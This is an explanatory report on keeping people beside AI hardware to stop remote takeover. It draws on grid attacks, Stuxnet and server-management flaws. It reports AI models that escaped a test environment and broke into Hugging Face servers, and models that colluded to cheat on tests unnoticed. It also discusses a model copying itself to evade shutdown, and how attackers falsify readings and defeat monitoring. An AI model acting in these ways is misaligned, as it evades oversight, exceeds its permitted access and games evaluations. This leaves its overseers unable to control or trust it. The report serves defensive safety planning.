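# Physical custody of AI hardware as a safeguard against remote takeover

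## What physical custody is and what remote takeover can reach

Physical custody is control of a machine or storage medium by authorised people who are beside it and can inspect, disconnect or withhold it. As a safeguard for AI, it means keeping trusted people, called custodians, next to the computers that run AI systems and the robots those systems control. It also covers the media that hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere.

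Physical custody is meant to protect against remote takeover, in which a human attacker or an AI system takes control of equipment through a network, against its owner's wishes. Operators run large computing sites mostly over networks, and the tools they would use to remove an intruder often depend on the same networks the intruder used to get in. If those tools fail or come under the intruder's control, a person in the room with the equipment may be the only one who can still act. So far, there is more evidence about whether that person would succeed from power grids, enrichment plants, nuclear weapons and aircraft than from AI.

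### Custody, ownership and guarding

A company can own AI chips without having anyone beside them. The chips may sit in a rented hall, run a second firm's management software and depend on a third firm for repairs. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, lists among the most urgent weaknesses to fix those for which several vendors and providers share responsibility. An owner in that position has custody only if a contract puts particular people next to the hardware and lets them touch it.

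Remote administration can take place within a single building. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *MA-4*, uses the term "local maintenance" only for work by people who are physically present and not communicating across a network connection. Work through a network is "nonlocal" even when the network is internal. A technician who works on a server over the network from a console down the corridor is therefore a remote administrator, and an intruder who can cut off an administrator on another continent can probably cut off that technician too.

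Guards at a fence control who enters a site but have little control over what happens at the rack. In a description of its data centres last updated in May 2024, Google uses the term "physical-to-logical space" for the area between arm's length of a machine and the software environment inside it. Some of Google's threat scenarios involve an attacker who already has legitimate access to the data centre floor. In some cases, the company encloses its racks so that no staff can reach the machines. The enclosure keeps out malicious technicians but also slows down honest ones, so anyone who sets up physical custody has to decide who can unlock it.

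### Who might take control from a distance

An outside attacker has to gain access through a software flaw or a person. *OT security* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that one-third of operators in a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, named phishing as the primary cause of their most serious cyberattack. Attackers also target the equipment around the servers. The Russian hacking group Killnet claimed to have access to 120,000 backup-power units on 6,000 networks, according to *State of CPS Security*, a 2026 study by Claroty, which sells protection for such equipment. Killnet had reason to inflate the figure.

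A vendor with maintenance access does not need to break in. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo, tested two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong, the Chinese maker of one of them, had digital access to its control systems for updates and diagnostics, and that in theory someone could exploit this access to affect the bus. Fortune (2025) went further, reporting that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. In a statement covered by Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that its updates need the operator's approval and do not affect vehicle control. Ruter found no misuse of this access, but an operator that relies on a vendor's restraint or security does not have full control of the vehicle.

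An insider is someone with authorised access who misuses it, or whose access others exploit. Insiders can do damage from home, without anyone in the server hall seeing anything unusual. In February 2025, a company that hosted US government data fired two brothers during an online meeting. They immediately began deleting databases and destroyed about 96 over several hours, according to the Justice Department.

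The newest potential attacker is an AI system running on the hardware itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) adds that OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails for the test. A year earlier, in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) had urged developers to treat AI models as a new type of insider and to contain them well enough that a model could not immediately copy itself out of the data centre or take control of it. Thiergart expected containment to buy time, but not to hold a superintelligent system indefinitely.

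Custody has an advantage against an AI system that it lacks against the human intruders, because the AI needs computers to run on. A power failure may serve a saboteur's aims, but it would stop a model whose only copy is on the machines in the room.

### How operators command a data centre from afar

Administrators usually control machines through server software, logging in over the network to start programs, stop them or move them to other machines. Anyone who steals an administrator's login can do the same and then change the passwords.

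Administrators can restart, reconfigure or power off a server through out-of-band management, a separate channel beneath the operating system that works even when that system is not running. A small computer on the server's main board, the baseboard management controller (BMC), provides this channel. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023), the controller runs independently of the operating system and keeps its abilities when the server is shut down. *Lights Out BMC Research*, by the network-security company runZero, adds that the controller stays reachable over the network in that state, so a server that looks off can still receive commands. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* states that the company's DGX H100 servers, built for AI work, rely on these controllers.

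In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium reported a flaw that shows what an intruder can do through the channel. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, is in AMI's MegaRAC, management firmware used in servers from many manufacturers. It lets a remote attacker skip the controller's login check and take full administrative control. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that the attacker can then install malicious software, tamper with firmware and even damage components by changing their voltage. From one controller the attacker may also be able to command the others on the same management network and force every server there to restart repeatedly. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, operators could not stop the restarts without physical intervention.

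On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first flaw in a baseboard management controller to be listed there. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the vendor's remedies or, if there were none, stop using the product, according to NIST's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2024-54085*. The listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw. The endless mass restart is weaker evidence because it is a scenario from Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, and not a reported attack.

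AMI issued patches, but the wider problem remains. In July 2026 the security company Lava counted 36,872 management controllers reachable from the public internet through an old management protocol (Plumb, 2026, *13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management systems*). In August the researcher HD Moore of runZero disclosed 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across eight vendors, most of them unpatched. A scan found about 51,000 devices answering on the internet, and exposure inside company networks was worse. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) notes that some of the affected machines had a million dollars' worth of AI-capable processors behind a web login with no password.

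Networked power strips, which the industry calls power distribution units, feed electricity to the servers in a rack and let administrators switch each outlet remotely, but an intruder can switch them too. CISA's *Dataprobe iBoot-PDU (Update A)* (2022) warned that flaws in one model could let an attacker run code on it without logging in. In 2023, researchers at the security firm Trellix described five vulnerabilities in the same product line, which SecurityWeek said attackers could use to cut power to connected devices. An intruder who controls the strip can also restore power that an operator has just cut remotely.

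Attacks through cooling and building controls are the slowest of these methods, but still fairly fast. Claroty says a single rack gives off more than 100,000 British thermal units of heat an hour, or roughly 29 kilowatts, so a site that loses its cooling must soon shut down or overheat. Claroty's survey of more than 750,000 devices in large data centres found that hardly any of this supporting equipment is directly exposed to the internet, but much of it is connected to a system that is.

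| Equipment | Devices surveyed | Directly on the internet | One step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 41% |
| Cooling and ventilation | 3,695 | 1 | 33% |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 20% |
| Building management | 39,335 | 266 | 14% |

These percentages measure proximity, and an intruder would still have to take the last step. That step may not be hard, because 88% of the building-management systems use insecure protocols, and the most common of these has no way to check who is sending a command.

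### What a network cannot reach

A command sent over a network can move only parts that have a motor, relay or circuit to receive it. It cannot plug a server's power cord or network cable back in, take a drive out of a locked safe, or move a breaker that works only by hand. A hardwired control is a switch or breaker of this kind. It acts through a direct physical connection, and software cannot override it. Many data centres have a large-scale version, the emergency power-off button.

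Engineers in other industries have built on this principle for some time. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, keeps a database of engineered controls, which *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* describes as acting "directly at the physical and algorithmic levels" instead of defending the digital layer. According to training material from the CAE Community, a cybersecurity education network, the test is whether the system stays safe even if its digital protections fail. The laboratory's category is wider than hardwiring because it includes algorithms. Hardwired controls are safer to rely on against takeover by a capable intruder.

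A control that a person can reach by hand may not be hardwired. A power button on the front of a server may only send a request to firmware, and a large breaker may have a motor that closes it again on a signal from the building-management system. Custodians need to know before an emergency which switches are hardwired. Hardwiring lets a person stop a machine that an intruder wants running, but it does very little to prevent an intruder from shutting a machine down.

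### Six questions for any case

The answers to six questions determine whether a custodian can end a takeover. The questions apply to a substation, a cockpit or a server hall, so very different cases can be compared.

1. Does the custodian notice? Being close to a machine is no guarantee. OpenAI's staff went weeks without noticing that a group of models had begun colluding to cheat on tests, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).
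2. Can they reach the equipment? Locked racks, electronic doors and plain distance all count against them.
3. Do they have a hardwired means to act? If every switch in the room goes through software, the custodian is one more user whom the intruder can lock out.
4. Are they authorised and willing? A technician who fears for their job may wait for a manager, and a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people for a sensitive act, adds a second person who can hesitate.
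5. Is there time? The brothers who deleted the government databases needed only hours.
6. Is the threat confined to that site? Cutting the power in one hall does nothing about a copy of the model in another. Some defences even help the threat to move: when sensors suggest that someone has opened a rack and a machine's case, Google's systems can shift the affected work to other machines or other data centres.

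The custodian needs a yes to all six, so the answers form a chain of conditional probabilities. Write N for noticing, R for reaching the equipment, H for having a hardwired means, W for being authorised and willing, T for having time and C for a confined threat. Then

P(success) = P(N) × P(R | N) × P(H | N, R) × P(W | N, R, H) × P(T | N, R, H, W) × P(C | N, R, H, W, T)

where the bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that one step holds, given that every step before it has held.

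If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of success, a figure chosen for illustration and not measured, a custodian would stop the takeover about 53% of the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.531). Making one step certain would raise the total only to 59%, while reducing one step to 50% would lower it to 30%. To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

The conditions in the formula matter because the steps affect one another. An obvious attack, such as restarting a hall full of servers at once, may do its damage in minutes, whereas a quiet intrusion can leave weeks to act but go unnoticed. An analyst who estimates the chance of noticing from obvious attacks and the time available from quiet ones will overestimate the chance of stopping an intruder. Failures can also share a cause. If an intruder in the building-management system silences the alarms and holds the doors shut,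 a second custodian who relies on the same alarms and doors adds little protection. The formula covers only the chance of stopping an intruder, not any harm that custodians might do themselves.

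## Restoring power by hand after the Ukrainian grid attack of 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers working over the internet cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and closing circuit breakers by hand. These were the first publicly acknowledged power cuts to result from a cyberattack, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

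The other main account is ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's response team for industrial control systems. American investigators travelled to Ukraine and interviewed staff at six organisations, but they could not examine the technical evidence independently, so parts of the account rely on the staff's memories. The US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers in a 2021 update to the alert.

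### How the attackers opened the breakers

The three companies distribute electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. Their substations contain circuit breakers, heavy switches that connect or disconnect an area. Dispatchers in control rooms operated many of these breakers remotely through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a type of industrial control system.

The attackers probably got into the companies' office computers by emailing staff Word and Excel files that contained malware. They then spent six months or more inside the networks, where they stole passwords. They used these to enter the control systems through the companies' own remote-access connections, which required only a username and password. SANS and E-ISAC found no sign that the attackers had exploited a software flaw. With valid logins, they could give any order a dispatcher could.

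The first breakers opened at about 3:30 p.m. The attackers took over dispatchers' workstations with remote-control software that the companies had installed, and disabled the keyboards and mice. The dispatchers could only watch as the attackers moved the cursor and opened one breaker after another. Within half an hour the attackers had struck all three companies. They eventually opened breakers at more than 50 substations, 30 of them belonging to Kyivoblenergo, which serves the region around Kyiv.

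The dispatchers tried to stop the attackers over the network and mostly failed. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) reports that at 4:10 p.m. staff at one company disabled an administrator account the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with a second one. Staff then shut down the entire SCADA system and finally the remote-access connection. One company cut off the attackers during the attack, but only in time to save a single substation.

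The attackers had also prepared to slow the recovery. Each substation relied on small converters that turned network messages into signals its equipment could use, and the attackers ruined some of these by overwriting their firmware. SANS and E-ISAC call this "blowing the bridges", because dispatchers who regained their workstations still could not have closed a breaker from the control room. The attackers also ran KillDisk, a program that erases files and stops a computer from starting, and flooded at least one call centre with thousands of automated calls. According to *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016), one control centre lost its backup power at 6 p.m. Its staff could no longer see the state of their network.

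### Why crews could close them again

The attack did not damage the breakers. Field staff went to the substations, switched the substations from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers on site, as SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* described two weeks later. Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all its customers by 6:56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after the attack began.

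The companies had no plan for an enemy using their control system against them. ICS-CERT credits the quick recovery to the companies' experience of operating the grid by hand. They had enough people to send out who knew what to do. Ukrainians had also lived with electricity rationing for much of the decade after independence, so power cuts were familiar to customers and staff.

Older equipment probably helped as well. Sobczak and Behr describe the infrastructure as Soviet-era, and it evidently still had controls that a person could work at the substation. SANS and E-ISAC suspect that the three companies attracted the attackers because they had also automated enough of their substations for someone to open the breakers remotely. The companies seem to have been fortunate that they had added remote control to equipment crews still knew how to run by hand.

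The companies were also lucky in ways they did not control. The attackers cut off a little over 130 megawatts, which SANS and E-ISAC rate as a minor loss for the national power system. The temperature rose above 10°C in much of the country that day, unusually warm for December, and hospitals had their own generators. In a larger blackout during a hard frost, the crews would have had much less time to do the same work.

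### What manual operation cost

Closing the breakers restored power but not the control system. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running their substations by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). They had to replace the ruined converters because even the manufacturer could not repair the firmware. They also had to assume that the attackers might still be in their networks, and Sobczak and Behr report that this concern kept the hardest-hit companies in manual mode for months.

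During that time the companies had to staff substations that had previously run without people, and data centres face staffing costs too. SANS also warned that running a network manually, without an automated dispatch centre, is a safety risk. Without a working system, a dispatcher can't see at once that a line has failed and has to wait for a call.

Utilities elsewhere might not be able to fall back on manual switching. ICS-CERT judged that American infrastructure relies more on automation and would need a comprehensive plan to get through a similar attack. SANS thought that more automated utilities might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Both were untested expert opinions from early 2016, but the reasoning is sound. Once a utility can switch remotely, its crews get less practice at switching by hand, and it has less reason to pay for manual controls when it next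 replaces its equipment. The utility can easily miss this loss because it doesn't need the manual skills until the remote system fails.

A year later, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, malicious software shut down a substation belonging to Ukraine's national grid operator, Ukrenergo. The company switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to a conference presentation by Slowik (2018). This second recovery shows that the first was not just luck. The faster start does not prove that Ukraine had learned from 2015, because restoring one substation is a far smaller job than restoring 50.

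### The Polish attacks of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and a smaller heat and power plant. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* (2026), Poland formally attributed the attacks on the farms and the large plant to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. Investigators have not named a culprit for the attack on the smaller plant.

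The wind and solar farms feed the grid through substations that are usually unstaffed. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, lists what the attackers did to the equipment there.

| Equipment | What it does | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Remote terminal units | Carry out the grid operator's remote commands | Loaded corrupt firmware that caused endless restarts, or deleted every file |
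| Protection relays, in two cases | Detect electrical faults and isolate them | Deleted system files, so the relays shut down and would not restart |
| Serial device servers | Connect older devices to the network | Reset them, changed the password and set an address that nobody could reach |
| Display computers, at some sites | Show the substation's state | Wiped the data |
| Firewalls | Control remote access | Reset them to factory settings |

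The farms kept generating electricity throughout, although the grid operator could no longer monitor or control them. Turbines and solar panels do not need constant instructions from the operator. SANS had made a similar point about Ukraine, that losing a control system does not cut the power unless something also opens a breaker. Repairs almost certainly required a visit to each site, since a device that keeps restarting or has an unreachable address cannot receive a fix over the network.

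The uninterrupted generation is weak evidence that a site can safely do without staff. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid that day. The industrial-security firm Dragos wrote in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* that similar access to more sites at once could have affected operations. A site that has lost its protection relays is also more exposed to the next electrical fault, even if it is still producing power.

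The attackers had launched a data-wiping program on more than 100 machines at the large heat plant when a security tool detected changes to decoy files and stopped the program. Custodians did not have to reach any machine by hand, and they probably could not have reached so many in time.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, is the closest Polish parallel to the Ukrainian case. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, the attackers entered the plant's network at about 5:30 a.m. They stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water-treatment system, then set passwords to keep the operators from restarting them. At about 7:30 staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. The plant was soon running again, and no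 customer lost heat.

The staff did this without knowing they were under attack. The plant blamed the shutdown on contractors who were doing maintenance at the time. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the repairs began, and could perhaps have stopped the turbine again. The resets also erased the controllers' logs, which later made the investigation harder. People on site can fix the faults they see without understanding the cause, but if they don't recognise an intrusion, the intruder can try again.

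The attackers had reached this heat plant through a router at a wind farm. The router gave them access to a private mobile-phone network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites, and on that network they found a controller at the plant that still had its factory password. The plant's staff could do nothing about the weakness at the wind farm, which was unstaffed and belonged to someone else.

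### Noticing at Bremanger and Oldsmar

In April 2025 someone remotely opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast. Norwegian media reported that it stayed open for about four hours before anyone noticed. Someone standing beside the valve could easily have closed it sooner, had they known it was open. The extra flow was roughly 500 litres a second, far less than the river could carry, and it did no harm. In August the head of Norway's police security service, Beate Gangås, blamed pro-Russian hackers.

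In February 2021 the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that an intruder had taken over an operator's computer at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He said the operator saw the cursor moving and immediately put the setting back. For two years people cited the case as proof of the value of an alert employee.

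In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the reported intrusion, called it a non-event and said that the employee had probably changed the setting by accident. The FBI said that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar therefore cannot count as a case of a custodian defeating an attacker. Even the original account offered limited support for physical custody, because the operator corrected the setting with the same computer that the intruder supposedly controlled, whereas the attackers in Ukraine had disabled the mouse.

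### The six questions in Ukraine

1. **Does the custodian notice?** The dispatchers noticed the attack as soon as it began, because their screens showed what was really happening. At the Natanz enrichment plant, by contrast, attackers falsified the readings. The Ukrainian companies missed the long intrusion beforehand. Idaho National Laboratory counted 34 warning signs that staff had a good chance of spotting in the 575 days before the blackout, though such signs are easier to pick out in hindsight.
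2. **Can they reach the equipment?** They could, but slowly. The substations were spread over three regions, and at one company the attackers had cut the internal phone lines to regional offices and substations.
3. **Do they have a hardwired means to act?** The crews did, at the breakers. The dispatchers had none in the control room, where every command went through software.
4. **Are they authorised and willing?** Closing a breaker was ordinary work for the crews, and everyone except the attackers wanted the lights back on. Shutting down the SCADA system was a harder decision, and at the company whose timeline is known it came more than 40 minutes into the attack.
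5. **Is there time?** There was enough to restore power but not to prevent the blackout. The attackers needed only about an hour.
6. **Is the threat confined to that site?** The attackers reached three companies at once, but the damage stayed where they had done it. After a crew had put a substation into manual mode and the control system was off, the attackers had no obvious way to open its breakers again.

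For Ukraine, the answer to all six questions is therefore yes only if success means recovering from the attack. If success means stopping the attackers before they achieved their aim, the answer to the fifth question is no for all but one substation.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A grid crew restores a service, while the custodian of a hijacked AI system has to stop one. Stopping is in some ways easier, because cutting the power to a rack takes less skill than running a distribution network by hand. The loss of manual skills therefore matters less among custodians than among the people who depend on the AI system, who would have to do its work themselves after the shutdown. Their reliance could give a custodian a reason to hesitate that the Ukrainian crews did not have.

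Partial success is also worth much less in securing AI hardware than in restoring power. Suppose that crews have an independent 98% chance of success at each of 50 sites, so that on average they succeed at 49. That is an excellent result for a power company, because nearly all its customers have electricity and the last substation can wait. If the sites are data centres that each hold a working copy of a dangerous model, the custodians must secure all 50, and their chance of doing so is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

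The number of sites may also grow beyond 50. Unlike a breaker, an AI system with access to its own weights and a network connection might be able to copy itself to another site while the crew is on the road. The six hours that were enough in Ukraine would then give it time to spread to places where nobody is standing by.

ICS-CERT's main advice after the attack does apply to AI data centres. It told operators to plan and practise for their control system actively working against them, and to include a safe shutdown in the plan. The Ukrainian companies had not done this but still recovered, because their crews knew the manual work from experience. No data-centre technician has comparable experience of shutting down an AI system that resists.

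## Operators misled on site at the Natanz enrichment plant

The Ukrainian dispatchers could at least see on their screens that someone was opening their breakers. At Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, staff worked near the machines while malicious software damaged them, and the screens showed nothing wrong. Security researchers found the software in 2010 and named it Stuxnet. Most outside observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant looked like a hard target for a cyberattack because it was underground, guarded, and air-gapped, meaning no network connected its control systems to the outside world.

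Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the isotope that reactors and weapons need. Natanz used an old and fragile centrifuge, the IR-1, in groups of 164 called cascades. The machines broke so often that Iran designed the cascades to keep running when one failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it and staff replaced it. Langner (2013) notes in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a detailed technical study of the attack, that a failed machine appeared on the control-room screens as a grey dot among green ones. Grey dots are visible even in official photographs of a presidential visit in 2008. Staff were used to seeing them, so they had little reason to suspect sabotage when another one appeared.

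### How Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges

The earliest known version of Stuxnet closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not leave, and the rising pressure strained their rotors. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, date this version to November 2007 at the latest. Langner believes that the attackers ended each run of the attack before the centrifuges failed en masse, because they only wanted the rotors to wear out early.

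A 2009 version of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges by changing their speed. An IR-1 centrifuge normally turns at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the program monitored the machines during normal operation for about 13 days, then sent commands to speed them up by roughly a third for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it sent commands to slow them almost to a stop and speed them up again, which took 50 minutes, and then it repeated the cycle. Each change took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

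Most remote takeovers depend on a connection that a custodian can unplug, but Stuxnet needed no outside instructions once it was in place at Natanz. Even the attackers had no way to stop it. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked Stuxnet's link to the attackers' servers, and Langner explains that it continued without them.

### What the staff saw

During the pressure attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the control room in a loop. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* quotes a New York Times passage comparing this to a "pre-recorded security tape in a bank heist". The automatic alarms received the same false readings as the operators.

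Researchers disagree about why the operators had no warning of the speed attack. Symantec found that Stuxnet recorded normal speeds and played them back during this attack too. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about the case. In his analysis, the malware suspended the controller's usual program, so the last normal values stayed in memory and any screen that read them showed a frozen number. This looked right because centrifuge speed hardly varies in normal operation.

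Walking over to the machines might not have helped. Langner tentatively assumes that the attackers altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that small controllers throughout the plant accepted any pressure as normal. The displays on those controllers would then probably have been wrong too. An engineer who inspected the software would have found nothing, because Stuxnet supplied a clean copy of the code it had changed. Symantec added that even operators who realised something was wrong might have been unable to shut down safely, since the malware also suspended code that may have handled emergencies. The "manual" setting on the screens did not avoid the problem, because according to Langner it meant that an operator clicked a mouse in the control room rather than turning a handle.

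The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think-tank. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded from quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit the plant, that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 installed in November 2009. Officials close to the agency put ordinary failures at up to 10% a year, or about 220 machines in three months at a plant of that size.

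Those reports cannot show what broke the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor equipment Stuxnet targeted, and they considered faulty manufacturing another possible explanation. Output of enriched uranium even rose over the same months. However, the normal speed written into Stuxnet matches the IR-1's, and the top speed in its code is close to the one at which the rotor would fly apart. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad also admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The figure of 1,000 is therefore best read as the number Iran replaced. Stuxnet probably broke some of these, but the share is unknown.

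### How Stuxnet crossed the air gap

An air gap blocks messages, but people still have to enter and leave to maintain the equipment. Engineers usually program industrial controllers from a laptop that they carry to the machine. According to Langner, the early version of Stuxnet could reach Natanz only on such a laptop or on a USB stick holding an infected file. He argues that the attackers infected contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's, and that the contractors then unknowingly carried the malware past the guards. In his view, unwitting insiders like these matter far more than the few who turn malicious.

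Symantec found evidence consistent with this route. Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used that record to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. One of them was infected only 12 hours after the makers compiled the version that reached it. Symantec suggested that the carrier may have been a contractor or an insider with a removable drive, but called this scenario speculation.

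Dutch journalists have described a more deliberate operation. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) cites a 2019 report in the newspaper de Volkskrant that an agent of the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had infiltrated Natanz and released the virus in 2007. The paper believed at the time that the agent was an Iranian engineer, but in January 2024 it named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, who did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) says the paper spoke to dozens of people over two years, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services.

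The later account has weak points. One of the paper's sources said that van Sabben had installed a water pump carrying Stuxnet. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* includes Langner's objection that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, could not confirm the story because the matter is still classified. It is also unclear whether van Sabben knew what he was delivering. Reports differ on when he died, with SecurityWeek putting it two weeks after the attack and DutchNews.nl two years after. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* also describes a dispute over how much the Dutch services knew and told their ministers. The identity of the carrier remains unproven, but the technical studies and both newspaper accounts agree that the malware came in with someone or something the plant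 had admitted.

In January 2025, Iranian vice-president Mohammad Javad Zarif acknowledged that Israel had supplied the enrichment programme with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*. Checking network connections would not have revealed the explosives. An isolated AI data centre would face the same difficulty with replacement parts, software updates on USB sticks and visiting technicians' laptops. Its custodians would have to inspect items brought on site as carefully as they guard the network.

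### Evidence that Stuxnet could not falsify

The staff at Natanz needed at least one measurement that did not pass through the infected controllers. Natanz already had far more instruments than the European plants its design came from, including vibration sensors on the centrifuges. But those sensors reported to the control system, so adding more of the same kind would not have helped. Langner thinks the attackers probably used the existing ones to judge when to stop.

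| Evidence | What it would have shown | Could Stuxnet falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room screens | Normal values | Yes |
| Digital pressure displays near the machines | Probably normal values | Probably |
| Mechanical dial gauge, if sensitive enough | Rising pressure | No |
| Sound, or a separate vibration recorder | Whole cascades changing speed | No |
| Frequency meter on a motor's power cable | Current alternating too fast or too slowly | No |
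| Count of broken machines | Unusual losses, after the event | No |

Listening was the cheapest of these checks. Langner writes that experienced staff in the cascade hall would have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. The frequency of the alternating current that feeds a centrifuge motor sets its speed, so someone who measured that frequency at the cable with a meter would have known the commanded speed whatever the screen displayed. Neither method would have exposed the pressure attack, which did not change the motors' speed, so a plant needs an independent check for each kind of damage its operators want to detect.

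The check also has to be running during the attack. Stuxnet interfered with the centrifuge speeds for 65 minutes in a cycle of about 54 days, so a technician who took one reading at a random moment would have had roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of catching it. Daily readings for a year would have raised the chance to only about 26%, while an instrument that recorded continuously would have captured every attack.

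### Whether it helped to have people there

People on site kept the plant working by replacing broken centrifuges from a large reserve, which Langner puts at about 5,000 machines in the summer of 2010, when some 4,000 were running. But they were connecting the new centrifuges to controllers that could damage them too. Like the staff of the Polish heat plant, they repaired the visible damage without knowing its cause. Crews in Ukraine, by contrast, could restore power manually because they knew which breakers were open.

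The inspectors were more useful as a source of evidence. Stuxnet could change a number on a screen but not the number of centrifuges in a hall, and outsiders know of the losses only because of the inspectors' figures. Those figures came out only every three months and did not show what was responsible. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, discovered the malware and reported it in June 2010. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that vigilant staff had caught the virus before it did any harm, which is hard to reconcile with Ahmadinejad's admission.

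A better argument for keeping skilled people on site is that their presence may have restrained the attackers. Langner calculates that the pressure attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller, but that Iranian engineers would then have examined the wreckage and found the cause fairly easily. He estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it. If he is right, the engineers' presence made the attack slower and more expensive. An intruder who wants to steal model weights would have less need for such caution, because the theft has to succeed only once.

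Of the six questions, Natanz failed the one about noticing. Staff could reach the machines and had months to act. It is not publicly known whether they had a hardwired way to stop a cascade safely, and nobody tested their willingness to use one. The threat also extended beyond the site. Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, according to Symantec. It sabotaged only equipment that matched its target, but an infected laptop could have brought it back to a controller that staff had just cleaned.

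### What a person beside a server can observe

Independent measurement also works in a data centre, within limits. Operators usually get power and temperature readings from management controllers and networked power strips, and an intruder who controls that equipment could send false ones. By clamping a meter around a power cable, a technician can tell whether a server is running, and roughly how hard, without relying on that equipment. The lights on a network port show that traffic is passing, and a separate device on the cable can measure how much. A technician can also count machines and drives, or spot a cable that should not be there.

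The technician cannot see what the model is computing. At Natanz, a reading of the centrifuges' true speed would have exposed the attack, because a centrifuge has a correct speed. A server's power draw does not separate legitimate work from harmful work, because the chips perform the same kinds of arithmetic whether a model is answering a customer or planning a break-in. Encryption hides the content of the traffic, and copying a file does not move the drive that holds it. The technician could plug in a laptop and check what the server is running, but the result would come from software that the intruder may control, as it did for any engineer who inspected the code at Natanz.

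Small jobs are hard to find even by measuring power. Suppose a hall has 1,000 servers drawing up to 10 kilowatts each, and an intruder uses eight of them. The extra load is at most 80 kilowatts out of 10,000, or 0.8%, which ordinary variation could hide. If the intruder's work displaces legitimate work on the same machines, the total may not change.

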